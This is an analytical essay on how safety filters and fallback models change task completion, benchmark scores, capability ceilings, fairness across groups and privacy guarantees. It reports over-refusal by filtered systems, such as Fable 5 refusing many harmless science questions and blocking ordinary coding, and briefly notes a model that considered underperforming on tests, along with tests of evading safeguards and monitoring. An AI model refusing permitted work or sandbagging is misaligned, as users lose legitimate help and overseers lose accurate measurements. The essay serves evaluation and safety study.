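Developers of language models have generally measured how often tasks are finished rather than proving that they will be. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) adapts shielding to conversation. An observer model checks each proposed response against a set of rules and can block it, have it regenerated or redirect the conversation. The paper does not claim an absolute guarantee even for safety, because the observer has to estimate the state of the conversation, and social norms are hard to write as rules.

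Long tasks are especially vulnerable to false positives. Suppose a task takes 100 harmless steps, a filter wrongly blocks 1% of such steps, and any block ends the task. If the errors are independent, only about 37% of tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰) avoid a block. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 90% do. Even if the errors are not independent, the filter blocks at most 100 × 0.1% = 10% of tasks at this lower rate, so the completion rate falls by at most 10 percentage points, provided that the company measured the false positive rate on steps from the same kind of task.

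Retrying can help if the errors are random. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of attempts, and each error is independent, it will block three attempts in a row only 0.0008% of the time. But a fixed rule blocks every attempt. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Its answers broke off at the name with an error message, and rephrasing the request did not help. OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake and should not have kept it out of answers. The rule satisfied a safety property, since the name never appeared, but it had no legitimate purpose. While it was in place, ChatGPT could not finish any task that required the name, such as alphabetizing a class list with a David Mayer on it.

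Evidence about a more recent case is much weaker. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an unsigned article on The AI Downside, a website critical of AI, collected complaints about Google's Gemini app after an update in late August 2026. Users reported that the app refused harmless fiction, cut off answers partway and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. These are individual reports, with no count of how many harmless requests failed before and after the update. According to the article, Google's release notes mentioned only the latest advances from its models, so it is also unclear from the complaints whether a filter, the system prompt or the weights had changed.

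## Capability limits and benchmark scores

A filter that stops harmless tasks also lowers a model's results on *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks that testers use to compare models, but some findings about ability survive the same filter. Suppose testers report that a model cannot write a working attack on a web browser and that it answers 60% of a set of science questions correctly. The first finding is a *ceiling*, a limit on what anyone can get the model to do. The second is a *score*, the average result of one procedure on one set of tasks. If the company then adds a blocking filter, the ceiling carries over but the score does not, because the filter may block some of the science questions.

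### When a ceiling carries over

Anyone who could attack a browser with help from the filtered system could also do it with the unfiltered model, by asking the same questions and ignoring any answer the filter would have blocked. So if the unfiltered model doesn't give enough help for the attack, the filtered system doesn't either.

With a fallback, some of the help comes from other weights, so the argument also requires that the fallback model be no stronger on the task than the main model. Comparing the two models' overall results doesn't establish this. Suppose the main model can find flaws in a browser but can't exploit them, while the fallback model can exploit a flaw it is given but can't find one. Each fails alone, but the pair may succeed if a classifier hands the conversation over just after the main model has found a flaw. The fallback model therefore has to be no stronger at any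 step where it might take over.

Numerical limits can fail in the same way. Suppose the main model solves tasks 1 to 5 of a set of ten and the fallback model solves tasks 5 to 8. If the filter flags tasks 6 to 8, the combined system solves eight tasks, although neither model solves more than five.

Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos 5 on every cybersecurity test in Anthropic's system card, so it met the condition as far as whole tasks can show. Opus 5 later took over Fable 5's blocked biology requests, which reopens the question. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on a composite of nine benchmarks, one point more than Fable 5 with fallback. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology. Any upper limit on what Fable's users can do in biology now depends on that judgment as well as on the tests of Mythos 5.

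The argument covers only filters and fallback. If the company adds a search tool in the same update, the system may be able to do things the model alone could not.

### How hard the testers tried

A successful test shows that a model can do something, but a failed test may only reflect poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. *Elicitation* is the work of drawing out what a model can do. If elicitation was weak in the original test, the reported limit may have been wrong before the filters were added, in which case there is no valid limit to carry over to the patched model.

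Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 show how much a model's scores can depend on elicitation, the methods used to draw out its abilities. On ExploitBench, the model has to write programs that exploit 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Telling the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised its average from 10.44 to 10.75 of 16 graded steps. The effect was larger on two tests of evading safeguards and monitoring. Mythos 5 at first did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but approached that model's original results after Anthropic optimized the prompts automatically or trained Mythos 5 on successful attempts. Even the helpful-only model in the biology tests sometimes considered refusing or underperforming, but Anthropic judged that this happened too rarely to change its conclusions.

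Whether a test detects a capability also depends on the number of attempts. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a test of five attempts would have had a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of recording no successes, and the testers might have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

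In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. But if the tasks were a random sample, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

### Nine flagged questions in a hundred

Testers must also decide how to score questions that the main model never answered. Suppose a filter flags 9 of 100 questions. The main model gets 50 of the other 91 right, and the fallback model gets 4 of the 9 flagged questions right.

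| Treatment of the flagged questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50/91 | 54.9% |
| Count them as wrong | 50/100 | 50% |
| Count the fallback model's answers | 54/100 | 54% |

A rival system that scores 54.5% on all 100 questions ranks below this system if the testers drop the flagged questions, but above it under either of the other rules. If the testers drop those questions, the comparison is fair only if they score the rival on the same 91 questions.

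The bare model's score could be anywhere from 50% to 59%, depending on how many of the nine filtered questions it would have answered correctly, so none of the three results measures it. Dropping the nine questions gives a good estimate only if they are about as hard for the model as the rest, and there is little reason to expect that because the filter selects questions by subject.

The cost of the filter is easier to see in a formula. Let f be the share of questions flagged, c the share of those that the main model would have got right, and b the share that the fallback model gets right. Compared with the bare model, the system with fallback loses

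f × (c − b).

A filter that fires often may therefore lower the benchmark score very little if the fallback model is nearly as good on the flagged questions. The formula assumes that the main model answers the unflagged questions as well as before. Anthropic made this claim about Fable at launch, saying that its performance in sessions without fallback is "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5" (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

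### Independent tests of Fable 5

The value of f varied widely between tests of Fable 5. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before its release, recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks in its ten-part Intelligence Index. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from other testers.

| Test | Tasks | Share flagged | Reported by |
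|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 20.9% | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | about 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| ExploitBench | Exploits for a browser engine | 99% | Anthropic |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from its compiled form | 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

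Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, counting the fallback answers that Opus 4.8 gave to the 9% of questions that were flagged. This was the highest score of any model, and Opus 4.8 came second with just under 46%. If the firm had counted the flagged questions as wrong, Fable 5 would have scored between 44% and 53%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the flagged questions as on the whole exam, its answers contributed about 4 points, and Fable 5 would still have come first with about 49%.

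In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on this exam without tools, 6 points above Fable's 53%. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how Anthropic and Artificial Analysis ran the exam rather than from the filter, since Opus 4.8 also scored about 4 points lower in Artificial Analysis's test than in Anthropic's.

The scoring rule mattered far more in the results of Vals AI, another testing company. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the API refused so many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that the company ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The difference implies that Fable 5 refused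 more than 37% of the questions.

Mythos 5, which has the same weights and no safeguards, scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's own test. The 55.56% score therefore mostly reflects the classifiers rather than a limit on the model's knowledge of science. A low score with filters on never establishes a ceiling for the weights. The score with fallback is close to that of Mythos 5 because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at these questions, so c − b is small even though f is large.

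The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% with refusals counted as failures, because most of the work it tests doesn't trigger the classifiers. An overall score can therefore change little even when the score in one subject drops sharply.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with or without the diverted tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished without fallback, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks. With the diverted tasks included, the pass rates were 22.0% and 24.0%. Fable 5 passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks alone. These rates are consistent only if about 15% of tasks were diverted, so the evaluators probably counted the 35% in the table on a different basis.

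Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more detail about the next model, enough to apply all three scoring rules to real data. SRE Bench, in the table below, is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks in which a fallback model took part | 23 | 195 |
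| Score counting the fallback's work | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score counting those tasks as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score dropping those tasks | 86.5% | 41.8% |

The three SRE Bench scores come from the same runs, but the highest is almost four times the lowest. The 41.8% score is based on only 67 tasks, which may be easier than the 195 that triggered the classifiers.

Scores also changed when Anthropic changed the classifiers. Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, retested Fable 5 after it returned from its suspension with a new cybersecurity classifier. The model scored 54.8% on the software benchmark APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points less than in June. It still ranked first, but its lead over Opus 4.8 had shrunk by about half, to 9.5 points. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Scores on professional-services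 tasks stayed essentially the same, which fits that explanation.

The tester's *harness*, the program that gives a model its tasks and tools, can have a similar effect. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on the biology benchmark SpatialBench-Verified in two harnesses, and the model refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on most of the benchmarks. So even a result labeled with the exact model and date may not apply to a developer who uses a different harness.

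### Anthropic's comparison of Mythos, Fable and Opus

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, and they score nearly the same on benchmarks where the classifiers seldom fire. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Fable 5. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use.

The classifiers fired more often on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A safety refusal occurred in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, after which Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. By the formula, a loss of 3.7 points with f = 0.209 means that the fallback did about 18 points worse on the flagged trials than Mythos 5 would have done. Fable 5 lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8, although the classifiers interrupted only a fifth of the trials. The lead seems to have come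 largely from the kinds of task that the classifiers flag. However, with 89 tasks and five attempts at each, chance could shift each score by a few points.

ProgramBench is the extreme case. Its tasks require working out what a compiled program does, and the cybersecurity classifiers block this because it is also a hacker's skill, even though the tasks sound like ordinary software engineering. Anthropic published scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, depending on how many working sessions the model got. It published none for Fable 5, which the public could not use to get the Mythos 5 result.

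Anthropic treated its cybersecurity tests in the same way, reporting results only for the model without safeguards.

| Test | What it measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Trials ending in a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Graded steps toward an exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model gained at least some control over writing to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
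| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced at the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The system card describes Fable 5's performance on cybersecurity tasks as "nearly identical to Opus 4.8". Anthropic inferred this from how consistently the classifiers fired. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 episodes. Even if the three missed episodes had each reached all 16 steps, the average over all episodes would have risen by at most 0.12 steps.

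The weak point of the inference is that the classifiers fired after an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, so the stronger model had already worked on the problem before the fallback could take over. Opus 4.8 may get further starting from that point than it would from the beginning. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, because the hardest steps usually come late in an exploit, but a direct test of Fable 5 with its fallback would have settled the question.

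### Weights without their filters

Even if Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, its score is not an upper limit on its capability, because the score depends on the classifiers' miss rate. A user who gets a request past the classifiers receives an answer from the same weights as Mythos 5. Anthropic calls breaking these safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters. Anthropic's system card states that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The company doesn't think such states are currently making this a priority.

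For this reason, tests that inform decisions about risk usually leave out the filters. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests with safeguards off because it considers the model's underlying ability most relevant to its risk assessment. UK AISI and CAISI likewise disabled the safeguards of American models whose weights are secret, to measure the most the models could do.

Filters still affect the decision to release a model. If the model's capability ceiling is low enough, filters are unnecessary for the danger in question, but if it is high, safety depends on the filters' miss rate and on keeping the weights secret. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models, so it added new biology classifiers to the public version. The company estimates that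 these classifiers significantly reduce the risk, but this estimate applies to the deployed system and would not hold for a stolen copy of the model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of training data

Moonshot could not rely on such filters, because anyone can download and run its weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, the company tried to limit hacking ability in the weights themselves. It removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the environments where the model practiced tasks, but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Its stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability.

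The company measured the effect by training a version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
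| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and put the released model below DeepSeek's instead of above it. By that standard, they served Moonshot's aim. But the released model still exploits four out of five flaws, so the cuts did not usefully limit its hacking ability. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general coding skill, since finding and exploiting a flaw requires understanding the program.

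Fable's classifiers keep most of Mythos 5's extra hacking ability from ordinary users but remove nothing from the weights. Moonshot's cuts to its training data removed much less hacking ability, but every downloaded copy has the same gap. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could fill that gap by training the model on the missing material.

More training can raise a model's capability limit, as it did for Moonshot's K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with substantially more training. Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, whereas K3 had solved a third of them. The limit that UK AISI and CAISI found for K3 in July therefore didn't hold for K3.1 Pro. On December 8, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the released model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with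 stronger defenses, and was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the hardest of the institute's networks.

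## Accuracy, coverage and fairness when some answers are withheld

Many published results about a model are averages. For example, a model might answer 80% of questions correctly, give error margins that contain the true value nine times in ten, or serve two groups of users equally well. No single answer can satisfy or violate such a property, so the proof that blocking preserves safety properties doesn't apply. A filter changes which answers testers count, so it can change the average even if it alters none of the answers it lets through.

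### Two groups of 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from each of two groups of users, and the company then adds a filter that withholds answers it scores as unreliable.

| | Right before the filter | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Right among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 4 | 6 | 86 of 90 (95.6%) |
| Group B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 31 | 9 | 39 of 60 (65%) |
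| Both | 160 of 200 (80%) | 35 | 15 | 125 of 150 (83.3%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 83.3%, while accuracy for group B falls from 70% to 65%. Part of the overall gain comes from group B's share of the delivered answers dropping from 50% to 40%. That change alone would have raised overall accuracy to 82%.

*Coverage*, the share of questions that get an answer, is 90% for group A and 60% for group B. Users in group B get fewer answers, and those answers are less reliable. Out of 100 questions, they now receive 39 right answers instead of 70.

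Let r be the share of right answers that the filter withholds, and w the share of wrong answers it withholds. Accuracy among delivered answers rises exactly when w is greater than r. For group A, w is 60% and r is 4%. For group B, w is 30% and r is 44%, so the filter is worse than random at picking out mistakes, and accuracy falls. Overall, w is 37.5% and r is 22%, so anyone who checks only overall accuracy will see a rise and miss the fall for group B.

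A company that knows only how often the filter fires can still calculate a lower bound on the accuracy of the remaining answers. If a share a of answers was right and the filter withholds a share f, accuracy among the rest is at least (a − f)/(1 − f), which is the accuracy if every withheld answer was right. With a = 90% and f = 2%, accuracy can't fall below 89.8%. With group B's figures, it could have fallen to 50%. The company has to measure f for each group, because a filter that rarely fires overall may fire often on a small group.

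### When withholding helps every group

A *selective classifier* is a model that answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested how raising the threshold affects different groups, using five datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have had treatment yet.

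| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy of the worst group as the model withholds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Hair color | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Tube or other support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
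| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Jones and colleagues formed a group for each combination of correct label and cue. They trained a standard model on each dataset without group labels, then raised the confidence threshold for answering. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group but from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the worst group was usually blond men, the model's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

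They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread the withheld ones across groups at random. The real models did substantially worse for the worst group, so their choice of which answers to withhold itself disadvantaged that group.

Jones and colleagues explain this using the *margin*, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold τ removes all answers with margins between −τ and τ. Their proof covers groups whose margins follow a symmetric distribution from a broad family that includes the bell curve. On such a group, a higher threshold makes the model more accurate if it is right at least half the time, and less accurate otherwise.

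For example, margins might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve centers on 0.5, 69% of the model's answers are right without a threshold and 82% are right with τ = 1. If the curve centers on −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%.

Withholding answers therefore helps every group if every group meets this condition, although the gap between groups may still widen. Group B in the invented example lost accuracy even though it started at 70%. That can happen if the model makes many very confident mistakes, which skews the margins, or if the filter relies on something other than the model's confidence. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device had skewed margins and started above 50%, and their accuracy rose and then fell.

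As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to do as well as possible on whichever group they handle worst, so that all groups start with similar accuracy. Withholding answers then helped nearly every group on all five datasets. This method requires training data with group labels, and a company can't apply it to a finished model by adding a filter. But the company can check whether the model is equally accurate across groups before adding a filter.

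### Prediction sets and the cases left after selection

*Conformal prediction* is a way to attach a guarantee to any model's predictions. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. (Statisticians call that probability coverage too, but here the word means only the share of questions answered.)

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will spend in intensive care, and a hospital wants intervals that are right 90% of the time. The hospital calculates how far off the model was for each of 99 past patients. If the 90th smallest error is three days, it reports each new prediction as plus or minus three days. If the new patient and the past ones are exchangeable, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee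 holds even if the model is poor, though the intervals will then be wide.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate can be much higher among a selected few. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the prediction sets had a stated error rate of 1%. Among the compounds that looked promising because their set contained only the answer "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. For example, if 100 of 10,000 sets are wrong and 90 of those errors fall among 300 promising compounds, the error rate is 1% overall but 30% among the compounds that chemists would test next.

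The more cases a filter removes, the more it can weaken the guarantee. If the stated error rate is α and the filter lets through a share q of cases, the error rate among those cases is at most α/q, since at worst all the errors get through. A 10% error rate can therefore rise to at most about 10.5% if the filter passes 95% of cases, while a 1% error rate can rise to about 33% if it passes only 3%.

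Jin and Ren restore the original guarantee by changing which past cases the new one is ranked against. Their method swaps each past case with the new case and checks whether the selection rule would still have picked the case now in the new one's place. The past cases that pass this check form a *reference set*, and the method calculates the interval from their errors alone. Jin and Ren proved that, given that the system selected the new case, the interval contains the true answer with at least the stated probability. The proof requires exchangeable cases and a selection rule that does not depend on the order of the past cases.

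For a filter that applies one fixed rule to each case, the reference set is the past cases that the filter would have let through. The company has to run its old calibration data through the new filter and recalculate, and repeat this whenever the filter changes. If fewer than 99 calibration cases pass the filter, the basic version of the method can guarantee a 1% error rate only by listing every possible answer.

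In tests on 41,127 compounds from an HIV screening dataset, ordinary prediction sets were wrong too often for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too cautious for those with the highest. With another common way of scoring errors, the pattern reversed, so adding a standard safety margin can't fix the problem. On hospital records, Jin and Ren selected patients whose predicted intensive-care stay had an interval at most five days wide, as a system might if it showed doctors only predictions that looked certain. For these patients, the ordinary intervals missed the true length of stay more often than stated, while the recalculated intervals kept to the stated rate.

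The restored guarantee is still an average over the selected cases, so one group among them can fall below it. An older variant that Jin and Ren build on calibrates each predefined category separately, which protects each group but requires enough past cases from each.

### Two fair parts, one unfair system

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair, so a company can't establish that a deployed system is fair by testing the model and the filter separately. The paper mainly uses *individual fairness*, which requires that two people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of each outcome.

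Their simplest example is a web page with room for one advertisement, where an advertiser offering jobs competes with one selling household goods. Suppose two visitors are equally qualified, and the job advertiser has an 80% chance of bidding for each. The household advertiser has a 70% chance of bidding for the first visitor, who is furnishing a home, and a 10% chance of bidding for the second. Each advertiser treats people alike if they are alike for its purpose. But if the household advertisement wins whenever both bid, the first visitor has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance of seeing the job advertisement, and the second has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance.

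Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks on which people differ, some bidders that are fair separately produce an unfair result together, whatever rule decides between them. Their general remedy is to pick one task at random and run only its bidder. This doesn't suit a safety filter, which has to check every request.

A filter takes priority over the model's answer, as the household advertisement does over the job advertisement. Suppose a model helps two equally qualified people, a pharmacist and a teacher, write job applications, and a filter for drug-related content blocks 30% of the pharmacist's requests and 5% of the teacher's. Even if the filter is fair at detecting talk about drugs and the model's answers are equally helpful to both people, the pharmacist gets help 70% of the time and the teacher 95%.

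Retries can also create a gap between groups that were equal at first. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success. In the other group, half the members always succeed and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. After two independent attempts, 93.75% of the first group have succeeded at least once, but only 87.5% of the second. Similarly, a filter that blocks two groups at equal rates on the first try may not give them equal access when people try again.

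The parts of a filtered system are often unfair even on their own. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' own rates of refusing to write toxic content varied with the demographic group targeted. A filter added to such a model adds its refusals to ones that already differ by group.

### Who gets blocked

Uneven blocking is an old problem in automated moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes research from 2019 in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. The training labels were part of the cause, since people labeled fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the writer's likely dialect.

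Recent filters have similar faults, though not all in the same direction. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested text filters that check requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 requests in five English dialects and checked that the meaning survived. One harmless request described an unmade bed with a laptop on it. In standard American English, an open-source filter called NSFW-T gave it a toxicity score of 0.07, and in African American English a score of 0.69, above the blocking threshold of 0.5. The filter's false positive rate on all 2,400 harmless requests varied widely:

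| Variety of English | Harmless requests blocked by NSFW-T |
|---|---|
| Jamaican | 8.0% |
| Standard American | 15.6% |
| Indian | 15.7% |
| African American | 32.4% |
| Chicano | 43.8% |

OpenAI's moderation service almost never blocked harmless requests in standard English. It caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard American English, but only 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Replacing NSFW-T with this service would therefore spare dialect speakers many false alarms but leave them less protected than other users.

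Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or to any unusual spelling. They added random typos to the standard requests until, by a numerical measure, these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. Dialect had a larger effect than the typos, by up to 28 percentage points. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each dialect removed the penalty, which suggests that the original training data caused it. The dialect requests were machine-written, so rates for real speakers may differ.

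Filters also react to the groups that a text mentions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on identity terms. The services blocked too many harmless descriptions containing words such as "Jews" or "Gays" and too many replies arguing against hate speech, but they missed hate speech that used coded language.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found differences of this kind in three filters built for language models:

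| Filter | Flagged sentences, cisgender mentions | Flagged sentences, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Llama Guard 3 also flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Stranisci and colleagues measured these rates on web sentences that at least one older filter, of the kind used to clean training data, had already flagged. The rates for ordinary text are probably much lower, and the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller. Two annotators who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the three filters flagged, but the sample was chosen to favor sentences on which the filters disagreed.

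Tests in English alone can miss differences between languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters for AI agents on translated requests. Some filters blocked too much after translation and others too little, but neither fault showed up in English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks. If a company reports only one false positive rate and one miss rate for a filter, readers therefore can't tell how it treats any particular group of users.

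### Verdicts that change with the context

A filter's error rates can also shift when the company changes another part of the system, for example by adding a search feature that attaches documents to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* measured this effect on five filters, using harmless Wikipedia passages as the documents.

For harmful requests, the filters changed 10.9% of their verdicts on average, with individual filters ranging from 3% to 24%. Of those changes, 72% were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about nine in ten of its changes were for the worse. When the filters judged models' answers instead, they changed 8.4% of verdicts. Of the 150 changes the researchers checked by hand, 64% were for the worse.

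The passages mostly pushed verdicts toward "safe". About 14% of verdicts changed on 1,569 harmless requests that filters often block by mistake. Only a third of those changes were errors, and the false positive rate fell. Adding a search feature can therefore make a filter look better to ordinary users while it lets more harmful requests through. A single attached passage caused most of the effect, and passages chosen at random also changed many verdicts.

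Neither of the two remedies in the study worked well. Letting one filter reason longer reduced the share of its verdicts that changed by only about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. Instructing the filters to ignore the documents made all five more consistent when judging answers, but for four of them, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were from right to wrong.

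## Privacy guarantees

A privacy guarantee limits what anyone can learn about the records used to train a model. Differential privacy, the strongest such guarantee in common use, still holds when a patch adds filters or fallbacks, or even changes answers, as long as the patch doesn't use the private records. Some filters have to use them, and those filters can leak data that the model alone would not.

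### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that takes in a dataset and produces a partly random result. For a language model, the procedure is training and the result is the weights. Let M be the procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

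The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. *Auditing Private Prediction* describes it as a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probabilities with and without the record. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can multiply a probability by at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by at most 2.72. δ (delta) is a small allowance, often around 1 in 100,000, for rare results that exceed this limit.

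The definition also limits how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. Let S be the set of results that lead the attacker to answer "yes". If the attacker answers "yes" 1% of the time when the record is absent, then at ε = 1 the attacker can answer "yes" at most about 2.7% of the time when it is present.

Now suppose that a company does something further with the weights, such as serving answers from them behind a filter. Call this further step g. Let T be any set of final outputs, and let g⁻¹(T) be the set of weights that g turns into an output in T. Then

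Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ g⁻¹(T)]
≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ g⁻¹(T)] + δ
= e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

The second line is the definition with g⁻¹(T) in place of S. If g uses random numbers, as a model does when it samples words, the inequality holds for each fixed choice of those numbers and therefore on average. This result is the *post-processing theorem*. The proof requires g to be the same function whether the dataset is D or D′, which is true if g does not use the dataset.

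The theorem covers more patches than the proof about safety properties, because g may change answers as well as withhold them. A new system prompt or steering vector keeps the guarantee if nobody derived it from the private records. A fallback model that never trained on those records also counts as part of g. If it trained on them with its own guarantee ε₂, the combined system has a guarantee of ε + ε₂, and the two δ values also add. If it trained on them without a guarantee, the combined system has none. The guarantee protects only training records, not what users type into a conversation.

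### Filters that consult the training data

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data, which researchers call *memorization*. A *memorization filter*, such as the one GitHub offers in its coding assistant Copilot, blocks output that matches training text. The filter must check output against the training set or a compressed copy of it, so it is a different function for training set D than for D′.

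Suppose D contains a sentence that D′ does not. With D′, the model produces the sentence in reply to some request with probability p, and the filter lets it pass. With D, the filter always blocks it, so the probability is 0. The definition then requires p ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be at least p, however large ε is. A guarantee with a δ of 1 in 100,000 therefore fails if p is greater than 1 in 100,000.

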